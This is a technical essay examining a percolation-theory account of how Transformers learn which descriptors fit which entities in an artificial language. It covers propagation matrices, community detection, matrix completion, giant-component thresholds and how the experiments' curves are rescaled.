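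The training text contains a walking man, a stoic man, a walking lawyer and a ringing telephone. It doesn't contain a stoic lawyer, which is a valid pair, or a ringing lawyer, which is an invalid one.

The concept propagation matrix of order $n$ is

$$T^{(n)} = (DD^{T})^{n} D,$$

where $D^T$ is $D$ with its rows and columns exchanged. The product $DD^T$ compares the entities with each other. To get the entry for Man and Lawyer, one multiplies their rows in $D$ position by position and adds up the results: 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 1. With entries of 0 and 1, this is the number of properties the two entities share. The diagonal holds the number of properties that each entity has itself. One propagation step then multiplies $DD^T$ by $D$:

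$$DD^T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry for Lawyer and Stoic is the dot product of Lawyer's row in $DD^T$, (1, 1, 0), and the Stoic column of $D$, (1, 0, 0). This gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 1, where $D$ had a 0. The entry becomes positive because Lawyer shares a property with Man, and Man is stoic. The entries for the seen pairs Lawyer–Walk and Man–Stoic rise from 1 to 2, so those pairs are still accepted.

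The Lawyer–Ring entry is still 0. Telephone is the only entity with an edge to Ring, so the entry could become positive only if Lawyer shared a property with Telephone, directly or through a chain of other entities. Every further step multiplies by the same $DD^T$, which has zeros between Telephone and the two humans, so the entry stays 0 for every $n$.

Each entry of $T^{(n)}$ counts the routes of exactly $2n+1$ edges between an entity and a property, including routes that go back over an edge. If the shortest path between them has $2k+1$ edges, their entry therefore becomes positive after $k$ steps and stays positive. A seen pair has a path of one edge, so it needs no steps. The shortest path for Lawyer–Stoic has three edges, with the single route Lawyer, Walk, Man, Stoic, so it needs one step. If the example also had a student who is stoic and tall, the shortest path from Lawyer to Tall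 would run through Walk, Man, Stoic and Student. That path has five edges, so the Lawyer–Tall entry would become positive only after two steps.

The size of the entries means little, since after five steps Man–Walk has reached 144 and Telephone–Ring is still 1, although the training text treats the two pairs alike. Lubana and colleagues therefore define generalisation by the share of all entity–property pairs whose entries are non-zero after unlimited steps, regardless of their size. With ten equal classes that share no edges, this share cannot exceed 10%. Unlimited propagation produces what *Matrix Completion for the Independence Model* (2014) calls the transitive closure of a bipartite graph, in which every entity in a connected component has an edge to every property in that component. The match with percolation is exact only in this limit, because a network that takes few steps misses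 pairs connected only by long paths, which also affects how sharp the transition is.

However, a pair can stay at 0 either because it is invalid or because the data lack the edges that would connect it. If the text had no walking lawyer, Lawyer would have no edges, and Lawyer–Stoic would stay at 0 just as Lawyer–Ring does. In the preprint, Lubana and colleagues wrote that a missing path indicates an invalid pair. The published version rightly omits this remark, since most missing paths early in training reflect a lack of data. Both versions still call pairs without a path "fundamentally unlearnable", which is true only until new edges create one.

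### Whether a network follows the paths

It remains a conjecture that a Transformer follows such paths. Lubana and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, based on the low likelihood of sentences with wrong-class pairs and the timing of the improvement.

A more direct test seems possible, because the researchers can record every seen pair. At each saved stage of training, they could sort the unseen pairs by the length of their shortest path and compare the probabilities that the network gives them. If the network propagates along paths, pairs three edges apart should improve before pairs five edges apart, and valid pairs with no path between them should not improve. The researchers could also divide the humans into two halves and withhold every sentence that would connect them. The percolation model predicts that the network would then treat the halves as separate classes throughout training.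 The paper reports neither experiment.

The published appendix also describes the inference in two ways that are not equivalent. In its example, the network may infer that a woman can jump from text showing that a woman and a student can both eat and that a student can jump. One shared property is enough for this inference. But according to the same passage, the network can place entities in one class if "enough properties are shared" between them. This criterion is based on similarity and might require several shared properties, whereas percolation requires only one.

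The difference between the two descriptions hardly matters late in training. Once every pair that can occur in training has appeared, each property in the base setting has edges to 13 or 14 entities, and each of these shares about 40 properties with any other entity of its class. An unseen valid pair therefore has around 540 paths of three edges. Almost any method that compares entities by their properties would accept it, so success at that stage is poor evidence for path-following in particular. The two descriptions differ early in training, when a typical unseen pair has one path or none.

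### What one false edge does

The example works because the human words and the telephone words have no edge in common. Suppose the training text also contains one sentence about a ringing man, perhaps because he was ringing a doorbell. This adds an edge between Man and Ring:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 & 4 \\ 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

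After one step, no zeros are left, so the rule accepts ringing lawyers, walking telephones and stoic telephones, and no longer separates the classes. The sizes of the entries don't distinguish valid pairs from invalid ones either, since the valid stoic lawyer and the invalid ringing lawyer both have a 1.

Lubana and colleagues avoid the problem in their example by entering ringing men and walking telephones as 0, even though they describe both as rare. Under their definition, a rare pair should have a small positive entry, and any positive entry is enough to connect two components. A cut-off could remove these pairs, but it would also remove rare valid pairs, which are the edges a network depends on early in training.

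A larger graph does not reduce the risk that false edges will merge separate classes. In the base setting, nine false edges in the right places would join all ten classes into one component. That is one false edge for every 27,000 pairs that can occur in training. The artificial language's type constraints prevent this, but natural text has no such guarantee.

The artificial language may also contain misleading pairs. One subject phrase in five joins two phrases with a conjunction, and the printed procedure doesn't require both subjects to come from the same class. If they can come from different classes, a sentence can put "telephone" next to a descriptor that belongs to "lawyer". A network that counted every entity and descriptor in the same sentence as a pair would form false edges from the start. It would need either enough grammar to tell which subject the descriptor belongs to or a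 grouping method that tolerates errors.

### Community detection

Community detection is the task of finding groups in a graph whose members have more edges among themselves than with outsiders. Its methods compare the density of edges inside and between groups, so a few stray edges have little effect. By late training, an entity shares about 40 properties with another entity of its own class, while one false edge gives it at most one property in common with any entity of another class. A method that counts shared properties could easily tell these cases apart, but one that only checks whether entities are connected could not.

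Researchers usually study the task in the stochastic block model, a random graph with planted groups. In a graph of $n$ nodes, two nodes in the same group share an edge with probability $a/n$, and two nodes in different groups share one with probability $b/n$. An algorithm for the task is given the edges but not the groups. Chin and Rao (2015), in *Stochastic Block Model and Community Detection in the Sparse Graphs*, showed that a simple algorithm recovers most of each group if the gap between $a$ and $b$ is large enough. The result holds for any fixed number of equal-sized groups, even when the average number of edges per node does not grow with the graph.

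*Spectral Thresholds in the Bipartite Stochastic Block Model* (Florescu and Perkins, 2015) quotes from earlier work an exact condition for two groups. An algorithm can do better than chance if $(a-b)^2 > 2(a+b)$, and otherwise none can. If $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, each node has on average 2.5 edges to its own group and 0.5 to the other. Since 16 is more than 12, detection is possible even though one edge in six crosses between the groups. If $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, the average node still has three edges, but detection is impossible because 4 is less than 12. Both graphs have a giant component with about 94% of the nodes, so a giant component is not enough for telling the groups apart once some edges cross between them.

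Florescu and Perkins extended this to bipartite graphs, which are closer to entities and properties. Their model has $n_1$ nodes on the smaller side and $n_2$ on the larger, and every node carries one of two labels. An edge appears with probability $\delta p$ if the labels match and $(2-\delta)p$ if they differ, so $p$ is the average density. At $\delta = 2$ no edge crosses between the groups, and at $\delta = 1$ the edges contain no information about the labels. The density at which detection becomes possible is

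$$p = \frac{1}{(\delta-1)^2\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}.$$

When no edges cross, the density needed to detect the groups is $1/\sqrt{n_1 n_2}$, the same density at which the giant component appears. Crossing edges raise it by a factor of about 1.6 if they make up 10% of all edges, four at 25%, and 25 at 40%, but it always scales with $n_1$ and $n_2$ in the same way. Because the percolation threshold shares this scaling, Lubana and colleagues cite the result in the preprint and argue that the network should also begin to distinguish the classes beyond that threshold. The published version contains neither the argument nor the citation.

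Florescu and Perkins's methods also resemble the propagation matrix. One algorithm finds nodes on the larger side with exactly two edges and joins the two neighbours of each. In the present setting, this connects two entities whenever they are the only ones seen with some property. Another algorithm starts from $MM^T$, where $M$ is the table of edges, so this is the same product as $DD^T$. It sets the diagonal to zero and splits the nodes by the signs of their entries in the second eigenvector. Without the zeros on the diagonal, it needs more edges, because nodes that happen to have many edges dominate the result.

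The result does not carry over directly to the artificial language. It covers two groups, whereas the language has ten. The guarantee that an algorithm succeeds just above the threshold also assumes that the ratio of the larger side to the smaller grows without limit, but the language has only 20 properties for every entity. In addition, "detection" requires only that the algorithm place slightly more than half the nodes correctly. Florescu and Perkins's guarantee for recovering nearly all of them needs a density higher by a factor of about $\log n_1$.

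Community detection still affects how to interpret the main experiment, because it gives the percolation idea a version that can tolerate false edges. A network that groups entities by similarity also seems more plausible than one that accepts every pair connected by a path. However, both versions predict that the point of emergence moves with the square root of the number of properties. Varying only this number therefore cannot distinguish them, but adding a known share of false edges could.

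### Low-rank matrix completion

Matrix completion is the problem of filling in a table from a few of its entries. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) gives the example of a table of viewers and films in which each viewer has rated only a few films. The missing entries can't be recovered unless the table has some regularity, and the usual assumption is that it has low rank. In a table of rank one, every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so all rows are multiples of one another.

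Suppose a rank-one table has 6 for Man–Walk, 3 for Man–Stoic and 4 for Lawyer–Walk. Lawyer's row must be two thirds of Man's, so Lawyer–Stoic is 4 × 3 / 6 = 2. The calculation uses the three known entries, which are the edges on the path from Lawyer to Stoic. *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012) shows that, in general, the known entries of a rank-one table determine the missing entries within each connected component and no others. *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2021) states that a rank-one matrix without zeros has a unique completion if and only if the bipartite graph of its known entries is connected.

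This result is the closest thing to a theorem behind the percolation account, but the two differ when no path connects a pair. If Telephone–Ring is 5, Lawyer–Ring could be any number, because nothing fixes the scale of Telephone's row relative to Lawyer's. Matrix completion leaves the entry open, whereas the propagation matrix has a 0 there, which marks the pair as invalid.

The difference matters because the training text contains only valid pairs. All the known entries are 1, and the simplest table that fits them has a 1 everywhere, including for ringing lawyers. That table has rank one, while the correct table, with ten separate blocks of ones, has rank ten. So a preference for low rank cannot by itself explain why a network rejects wrong-class pairs. The network also has to learn from the absence of those pairs in the text. Training to predict the next word encourages this somewhat, because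 any probability the network gives to "ringing" after "lawyer is" reduces what is left for the words that do occur there.

The theory also shows that completing the table takes much more data than forming a giant component. Candès and Recht point out that no method can fill in a row or column without any known entries, so every entity and every property must have at least one edge. A giant component leaves some nodes out. According to *Sufficient conditions for bipartite rigidity, symmetric completability and hyperconnectivity of graphs* (2025), about $m \log m$ randomly chosen entries are necessary and sufficient for a typical matrix of any fixed rank, where $m$ is the length of the longer side. For one class of the base setting, with 1,800 properties, that is about 13,500 pairs, compared with about 400 for a giant component to first appear.

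Lubana and colleagues hypothesize that at the percolation threshold the Transformer moves from sparse pairs to "a complete representation of concept classes". By this comparison, that claim is too strong, because the giant component has only begun to form at the threshold, and a complete representation would take more than 30 times as many pairs. The weaker claim that the threshold marks the start of the improvement is more reasonable, because the scores are averages and can rise while many pairs are still out of reach. The two conditions also predict different delays when the number of properties doubles, by a factor of 1.4 for the start of the giant component and about 2.2 for full connection.

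Even when there are enough entries in principle, a practical method may not be able to use them. The result about $m \log m$ entries doesn't include an algorithm. Candès and Recht use an algorithm that looks for the table with the smallest sum of singular values (a stand-in for rank), but their guarantee for an $n \times n$ table of low rank requires on the order of $n^{1.2}\log n$ entries. A Transformer trained with a limited number of updates might likewise need more pairs than an estimate from the graph alone.

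Above rank one, a path is no longer enough to determine a missing entry. *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012) shows that the positions of the known entries still decide whether completion is possible, but the graph has to satisfy stronger conditions. *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* (2009) compares the problem to a framework of bars and joints, which can be connected and still bend. A graph without loops can be enough at rank one, but rank two needs additional edges to brace it. Classes whose members all accept the same properties are the rank-one case. Natural language probably has a higher rank, since whether a word fits "lawyer" depends on several features at once, such as being human, being an adult and having a profession.

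Exceptions, such as birds that cannot fly, are even harder. Candès and Recht give the example of a table with a single 1 in the corner and zeros everywhere else. Someone who saw a random 90% of the entries would have a 10% chance of missing the 1, and could not then infer it from the entries they saw.

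## Where the threshold lies in a bipartite graph

In the base setting, one class has 162,000 valid pairs, but a giant component starts to form when about 400 of them are seen pairs. Lubana and colleagues use this threshold to predict how the point of emergence moves when the number of properties changes. The formula for the threshold can be derived with school algebra, but it describes only when the giant component starts to form. Most properties join the component later and by a different rule.

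### Following the edges

Suppose every valid pair in a class is a seen pair with the same probability $p$, independently of the other pairs. The class has $|E|$ entities and $|K|$ properties. Now follow an edge from an entity to a property, say from "lawyer" to "stoic". The class has $|E|-1$ other entities to which "stoic" could have an edge, so on average $p(|E|-1)$ further edges lead on from "stoic". Each of these ends at another entity, such as "man", and from there an average of $p(|K|-1)$ further edges lead to new properties. So one edge from an entity to a property produces, two steps later,

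$$p(|E|-1) \times p(|K|-1)$$

new edges of the same kind.

If this product is 0.5, then 100 edges lead to 50, those lead to 25, and the search soon runs out. If it is 2, then 100 edges lead to 200 and those to 400, and the growth stops only when the search has covered a sizeable part of the graph. The threshold is the value of $p$ at which the product is 1:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(|E|-1)(|K|-1)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}}.$$

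A class has $|E||K|$ valid pairs, so the number of seen pairs at the threshold is $p_c|E||K|$, or about $\sqrt{|E||K|}$.

With 90 entities and 1,800 properties, $p_c$ is about 0.0025, or about 402 seen pairs. (Keeping the two "−1" terms gives 405.) At this threshold, the average entity has about 4.5 edges and the average property has about 0.22, and the product of these averages is 1. About 80% of the properties have no edges.

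The argument assumes that each further edge leads to a node the search has not yet visited. This is nearly always true in a large graph with few edges. Below the threshold, the average number of entities in the component of a randomly chosen entity is then $1/(1-x)$, where $x$ is the product above. Huberman and Hogg's model of processes that trigger one another has the same formula. With half the edges needed to reach the threshold, $x$ is 0.25 and the average is 1.3 entities. With 90%, $x$ is 0.81 and the average is 5.3.

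### When some nodes have many more edges

A node's degree is its number of edges. In the calculation above, the number of further edges at a node is nearly the same as the average degree, but only because the edges are placed uniformly at random. Suppose instead that half the properties have one edge and the other half have three, so the average degree is 2. Three quarters of all edges end at the properties with three edges, each of which has two further edges. Following an edge to a property therefore leads to an average of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 further edges, which is more than the 1 given by subtracting the edge already followed from the average degree.

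In general, a search is $k$ times as likely to arrive at a node of degree $k$ as at a node of degree 1, and it then finds $k-1$ further edges. The average number of further edges is therefore $\langle k(k-1)\rangle / \langle k\rangle$, where the angle brackets stand for an average over all nodes on one side of the graph. In 2001, Newman, Strogatz and Watts, in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, derived the condition for a bipartite graph, which they pictured as a network of actors and films. The giant component first appears when

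$$\frac{\langle k(k-1)\rangle_E}{\langle k\rangle_E} \times \frac{\langle k(k-1)\rangle_K}{\langle k\rangle_K} = 1.$$

Lubana and colleagues apply this to a graph that keeps each edge of some fuller graph with probability $p$. Keeping a share $p$ of the edges multiplies the number of further edges on each side by $p$, so the threshold is

$$p_c = \sqrt{\frac{\langle k\rangle_E \langle k\rangle_K}{\langle k(k-1)\rangle_E \langle k(k-1)\rangle_K}},$$

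with the averages taken over the fuller graph. If that graph contains every valid pair, each entity has degree $|K|$ and each property has degree $|E|$, and the formula reduces to the simpler one above.

The artificial language doesn't quite fit that case, because only 15% of the valid pairs can ever occur in training. For one class, the graph of these possible pairs has about 24,300 edges, with about 270 at each entity and 13 or 14 at each property. The formula gives a threshold of about 1.7% of these edges, which is again about 405 seen pairs. The restriction doesn't change the count because pairs drawn at random from a random 15% are still a random sample of all the valid pairs.

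Newman and colleagues derived their condition without a rigorous proof. Blasiak and Durrett (2005), in *Random Oxford Graphs*, gave a proof for a closely related random graph in which every node has at least one edge. If the product is below 1, the largest component grows only as the logarithm of the number of nodes. If it is above 1, there is a giant component, and the second-largest component grows only logarithmically. *Giant Component in Random Multipartite Graphs with Given Degree Sequences* (2013) studies the same problem for graphs with more than two kinds of node. A model that also included the verbs would need such a graph.

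Blasiak and Durrett used bipartite graphs to compare genomes. An edge joins a chromosome of one species to a chromosome of another if parts of the two correspond. For humans and a colobine monkey, the product is about 0.3, and the largest component has six nodes. For humans and dogs, it is about 4.2, and the graph has one giant component and three components of two nodes each. For humans and elephants, the product is 1.7 and the graph has only 49 nodes. Blasiak and Durrett found it hard to recognise a giant component there, although one component has 32 of the nodes.

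The formula uses only degrees, but real networks have other regularities. Newman and colleagues compared the average number of co-workers that the degrees predict with the number in real data. For directors of large American companies, the prediction was 14.5 and the true number was 14.4. For physicists who write papers together, the prediction was 16.7 and the true number was 9.3, probably because the same people collaborate repeatedly. If words in natural text also tend to appear with the same partners, many further edges lead back to nodes the search has already visited, and the giant component needs more edges than the formula gives.

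### The number of classes

Lubana and colleagues give the threshold in terms of all the entities and properties in the language, although no edge ever joins two classes. For equal classes, the total number of edges comes out the same. Suppose $C$ classes divide the entities and properties equally. Each has $|E|/C$ entities and $|K|/C$ properties, so it needs

$$\sqrt{\frac{|E|}{C} \times \frac{|K|}{C}} = \frac{\sqrt{|E||K|}}{C}$$

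seen pairs, and all $C$ classes together need $\sqrt{|E||K|}$. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties this is about 4,025, whether ten classes need 402 each or two classes need 2,012 each.

Dividing by the number of entities gives a simpler condition, that the giant components appear when the average entity has $\sqrt{|K|/|E|}$ seen properties, which is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, in the base setting. This number does not depend on the number of classes, but the density of edges within a class at the threshold does. With ten classes, that density is 0.0025. The density for the whole language, $1/\sqrt{|E||K|}$, is 0.00025 because it also counts the 90% of entity–property combinations that are invalid.

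With 32 descriptive sentences per batch, the training text contains 4,025 different pairs after about 130 iterations, but performance on the descriptive type check starts to rise only at about 10,000 iterations. The formula alone therefore does not predict the point of emergence, though it could still predict how that point moves.

### Entities join before properties

Above the threshold, the giant component contains a share $S_E$ of the entities and a share $S_K$ of the properties. An entity stays outside it only if none of its properties is inside. A given property is both a neighbour of the entity and inside the component with probability $pS_K$, so all $|K|$ properties fail to connect the entity with probability $(1-pS_K)^{|K|}$, which is close to $e^{-p|K|S_K}$. The same reasoning applies to a property, and this gives two equations:

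$$S_E = 1 - e^{-p|K|S_K}, \qquad S_K = 1 - e^{-p|E|S_E}.$$

Newman and colleagues print the two combined into one. They have no solution in simple closed form, but one can guess a value for $S_E$, calculate $S_K$ from it, use that to calculate a better $S_E$, and repeat until the values settle. For one class of the base setting, the results are:

| Seen pairs | Multiple of the threshold | Entities in the giant component | Properties in the giant component | Valid pairs connected |
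|---|---|---|---|---|
| 402 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 443 | 1.1 | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| 604 | 1.5 | 79% | 23% | 18% |
| 805 | 2 | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 1,207 | 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 49% |
| 2,012 | 5 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 4,025 | 10 | 100% | 89% | 89% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, because a path connects an entity and a property if both are in the giant component. Smaller components add very little. The values are for a very large graph with the same ratio of properties to entities, and the values for a single class of 90 entities would scatter around them. *Asymptotic normality of the giant component size in a random bipartite graph* (2026) proves that the size of the giant component follows a bell curve across random graphs with the same number of nodes on each side.

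At twice the threshold, the average entity has nine edges, and at least one of them almost certainly leads into the giant component. But the average property has only 0.45 edges, and 64% of properties have none. The path-following rule would accept about a third of all valid pairs at this point, and nearly all the valid pairs it rejects would involve a property outside the giant component.

Many of the connected pairs are not close together. At twice the threshold, an entity has about nine seen properties, and each propagation step multiplies the number within reach by about four. That gives 36 after one step, 143 after two and 572 after three, out of about 626 properties in the giant component. So the rule needs three or four steps to make use of most of the paths that exist. (The multiplication overestimates the later figures slightly, since some routes lead to the same property.)

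A property cannot belong to the giant component without an edge, and each edge ends at only one property. To bring in half of the 1,800 properties therefore takes at least 900 seen pairs, however luckily they fall. The equations give the actual number. Nearly all the entities are in the giant component by then, so $S_K$ is about $1 - e^{-p|E|}$, and it reaches one half when $p|E|$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The number of seen pairs at that point is

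$$p|E||K| \approx 0.69\,|K|,$$

or about 1,250 for one class. This number is proportional to $|K|$, and not to $\sqrt{|K|}$. Lubana and colleagues do not make this calculation, although it follows directly from the standard equations for the model they use.

In the experiments, the number of properties ranges from 14,800 to 38,800, a factor of 2.6. Over that range, the number of seen pairs at which the giant component first appears increases by a factor of 1.6, the square root of 2.6. The number needed to connect half of all valid pairs increases by a factor of 2.6. For a lower level, such as 10% of the valid pairs, solving the equations gives a factor of about 1.7. The predicted square-root scaling therefore applies only to the start of the curve. A researcher who tests the percolation account by comparing the curves at half their height should find a delay nearly proportional to the number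 of properties.

Connecting the last properties takes even more edges. Blasiak and Durrett, citing a result by Saltykov, state that a random bipartite graph becomes connected at about $M\ln(M+N)$ edges, where $M$ is the number of nodes on the larger side and $N$ the number on the smaller. For one class this is about 13,600 seen pairs, close to the number that matrix completion requires.

### How fast the giant component grows

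Physicists use a critical exponent $\beta$ to describe how an order parameter grows just above a threshold. Here the order parameter is the size of the giant component, which is proportional to $(p-p_c)^\beta$ just above $p_c$, so it grows linearly if $\beta = 1$ and quadratically, with an initial slope of zero, if $\beta = 2$.

The value for a random bipartite graph is easiest to find when both sides have $n$ nodes. The two shares are then equal, and with $c = pn$ the equations become $S = 1 - e^{-cS}$, the same as for an ordinary random graph. For a small number $z$, $1 - e^{-z}$ is close to $z - z^2/2$. Just above the threshold $S$ is small, so

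$$S \approx cS - \frac{c^2S^2}{2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad S \approx \frac{2(c-1)}{c^2}.$$

At $c = 1.01$ the giant component has about 2% of the nodes, and at $c = 1.02$ about 4%. Doubling the distance from the threshold doubles the component's size, so $\beta$ is 1. *Component behaviour and excess of random bipartite graphs near the critical point* (2021) proves the same linear growth. Just above the threshold, at $c = 1+\varepsilon$, the largest component has about $4\varepsilon n$ of the graph's $2n$ nodes, split almost equally between the two sides.

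When the two sides of the graph differ in size, the giant component's share of each side still grows linearly just above the threshold, with exponent 1, but the slopes change. For one class of the base setting, if the number of edges exceeds the threshold by a small fraction $\delta$, the giant component contains about $3.3\delta$ of the entities and $0.73\delta$ of the properties.

The share of connected pairs is the product of the two shares, about $2.4\delta^2$, so it grows as the square of the distance from the threshold. Solving the full equations at 5% and 10% above the threshold shows that the share of entities in the giant component nearly doubles, from 15% to 28%, while the share of connected pairs grows by a factor of about 3.5, from 0.5% to 1.8%.

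Lubana and colleagues derive $\beta = 1$ for the number of nodes in the largest component, but they define generalisation by the share of connected pairs, for which the exponent is 2. An ability that followed the share of connected pairs would therefore grow more gradually at first than the giant component, with no jump or sudden change in slope at the threshold, and its early growth would be hard to see in a noisy score. This is another reason not to take the word "discontinuous" in their definition of emergence literally.

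*Percolation on complex networks* (2021) explains that the threshold differs from network to network, but whole families of networks share the same exponents. The exponents for networks without a spatial layout, including $\beta = 1$, are called mean-field exponents. Newman and colleagues calculated another exponent, which describes component sizes exactly at the threshold. There, the probability that a random node belongs to a component of $s$ nodes falls as $s^{-3/2}$, so a size four times as large is one-eighth as likely. Their result holds for almost any distribution of degrees, but it fails if a few nodes have an extremely large number of edges.

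### Common and rare words

The uneven word frequencies of natural text change both the threshold and the way the giant component grows.

Suppose a tenth of the properties in a class account for half of the seen pairs, and the edges otherwise fall at random. A search now arrives at common properties much more often, and these have more further edges. The general condition puts the threshold at about 240 seen pairs, down from 402. But the rare properties have to wait longer for their first edge, so half of all properties are in the giant component only after about 1,900 seen pairs, up from 1,250. Uneven frequencies thus make the giant component appear earlier and fill up more slowly. (This calculation, too, is an application of the standard equations and not a result from the experiments.)

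*On random bipartite graphs evolving by degrees* (2025) studies a graph in which the inequality arises by itself, because new edges favour nodes that already have many. Two parameters, $\alpha$ for one side and $\beta$ for the other (here unrelated to the critical exponent), determine how strong the preference is, and smaller values mean a stronger one. For a graph with $|E|$ and $|K|$ nodes on its sides, the paper's threshold amounts to

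$$\frac{\sqrt{|E||K|}}{\sqrt{(1+1/\alpha)(1+1/\beta)}}$$

edges. When both parameters are very large the preference disappears and the formula gives the familiar square root. When both are 1, the giant component needs only half as many edges, or about 201 in a class of the base setting.

More extreme inequality can remove the threshold altogether. Many networks have roughly a power-law distribution of degrees, in which the share of nodes with degree $k$ is proportional to $k^{-\lambda}$. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the heavier the tail, meaning that nodes with enormous degrees are more common. In 2002, Cohen, ben-Avraham and Havlin, in *Percolation Critical Exponents in Scale-Free Networks*, calculated what happens when one removes nodes at random from an ordinary network of this kind:

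| Exponent of the degree distribution | Threshold | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda > 4$ | positive | 1 |
| $3 < \lambda < 4$ | positive | $1/(\lambda-3)$ |
| $2 < \lambda < 3$ | zero | $1/(3-\lambda)$ |

For $\lambda$ between 3 and 4, $\beta = 1/(\lambda-3)$ is greater than 1, so the giant component grows more gradually at first. For example, $\beta$ is 2 at $\lambda = 3.5$ and 4 at $\lambda = 3.25$. Cohen and colleagues therefore class these transitions as third-order or higher, meaning they are smoother than the second-order transition in a simple random graph. Lubana and colleagues write that the same formula holds for bipartite graphs, but do not include the proof. If so, the share of connected pairs at $\lambda = 3.5$ would grow as the fourth power of the distance from the threshold.

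For $\lambda$ below 3, the average of $k(k-1)$ grows without limit as the network grows, because the few largest nodes dominate it. Reaching one of these nodes leads to so many further edges that a giant component forms even when only a tiny share of the network's edges is present. In a bipartite graph, the threshold depends on the product of the two sides' averages, so one heavy-tailed side is enough to bring it to zero. *Scaling and universality for percolation in random networks* (2024) argues that zero is then not a true critical point, since there is no disconnected phase below it.

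The exponent $\beta$ in this last range also depends on whether one removes nodes or edges. *Percolation on complex networks* notes that Radicchi and Castellano later found a different value for the removal of nodes. This may be because the formula by Cohen and colleagues for the size of the giant component contains the share of remaining nodes as a separate factor, which also goes to zero at a threshold of zero. Seen pairs are edges, so the value in the table applies to them.

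Every vocabulary is finite, so a real network always has a largest degree and a positive threshold. But the threshold falls as the network grows. Cohen and colleagues estimate that at $\lambda = 2.5$ it is proportional to $N^{-1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of nodes, so a network a thousand times larger has a threshold ten times lower. The exponents would be harder to measure from a language model's learning curve than in simulations of heavy-tailed networks, where *Self-similar Dynamics in Percolation and Sandpile* (2026) points out that they are already hard to measure because the finite-size corrections are large.

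## Does the point of emergence move as predicted

If the number of entities stays fixed, the percolation model predicts that the point of emergence moves in proportion to $\sqrt{|K|}$, so four times as many properties should double the number of iterations before the network starts to match descriptors to entities. Lubana and colleagues found roughly the predicted delay in free generation. In unscrambling, the point of emergence moved much further on most measures, and the model does not explain why. The improvement also starts at a far later iteration than the formula suggests.

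### Sixteen languages

Lubana and colleagues raised the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800 across a series of 16 languages. They repeated the series with 1,800 entities and with 2 classes, using three random seeds per language, for up to 144 training runs, although a few crashed.

Over this range, the model predicts that emergence is delayed by a factor of 1.6. If the improvement starts at iteration 10,000 with 18,000 properties, it should start at about iteration 9,100 in the smallest language and 14,700 in the largest.

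Grammaticality and the relative type check rose at about the same time in every language. This agrees with the percolation model, but almost any other explanation would predict it too, since the grammar and the 200 verbs never changed. The descriptive type check's early rise to slightly above chance did not move either. Only its rise at the start of the third phase came later when there were more properties.

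### How the curves are compared

It is difficult to pinpoint the iteration at which a noisy curve starts to rise, so Lubana and colleagues mostly used data collapse. They divided the iterations by a power of $|K|$ and checked whether the curves from different languages coincided. For a power of 0.5, the divisor is about 122 in the smallest language and 197 in the largest, so the predicted starts at iterations 9,100 and 14,700 both become about 75. If the true shift followed a different power, the rescaled starts would differ.

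The heights of the curves can also depend on the number of properties. For example, the average probability of a valid descriptor can be at most 0.00068 in the smallest language and 0.00026 in the largest, so the curves would differ in height even if the networks had learned equally well. Lubana and colleagues therefore sometimes divide the vertical axis by a power of $|K|$ as well. They argue this is legitimate because none of their scores directly measures the size of the giant component, and a score may depend on $|K|$ in its own way.

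The argument is reasonable, but a second adjustable power makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a score grows as $t^a$, where $t$ is the number of iterations. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor $s$ then has the same effect as changing the height by a factor $s^a$. Where the curve follows this power law, any horizontal power therefore gives a perfect collapse with a matching vertical power. Only the bend where the growth starts can be used to tell which horizontal power is right.

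In the base setting, the score on the descriptive type check rises from about 15% to 33% as the data increase tenfold, so $a$ is about 0.34. Changing the horizontal power from 0.5 to 0.85 would move the largest language's curve by a factor of 1.4 relative to the smallest, and a 12% change in height would hide this shift. Lubana and colleagues report that, for the average probability in free generation, any power between 0.5 and 1.0 could give the best collapse when they rescale both axes. They choose 0.5 because it aligns the bends better when they rescale only the horizontal axis.

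### The exponents

Two of the scores in the table measure rank. The normalised rank is a valid descriptor's place in the network's list of words ordered by probability, divided by $|K|$. With ten classes, it would average 0.05 for a network that gave all the valid descriptors equal probability and every other word a lower one, and 0.5 for a network that ranked words at random. The top-K score is the share of valid descriptors that rank within the first $|K|/C$ places, where $C$ is the number of classes.

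| Task and score | Base setting | 1,800 entities | 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation: relative type check | no shift | no shift | no shift |
| Free generation: descriptive type check, check of all constraints | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Free generation: average probability, sentence likelihood, normalised rank, top-K | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: normalised rank, top-K | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
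| Unscrambling: exact match, per-token accuracy, accuracy on descriptive sentences | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling: average probability | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling: sentence likelihood | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With an exponent of 0.5, an ability takes 1.6 times as long to emerge in the largest language as in the smallest. The factor is 4.2 for an exponent of 1.5 and 6.9 for an exponent of 2. The best evidence for the prediction is that the exponent is 0.5 in all three series for the descriptive type check, the score closest to what the model describes.

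Lubana and colleagues judged the collapse by eye and gave no margins of error. All the exponents in the table are multiples of 0.5, so each is best read as the closest of a few candidates. For example, comparing several powers for the average probability in unscrambling with 1,800 entities suggests an exponent between 1.5 and 2.0.

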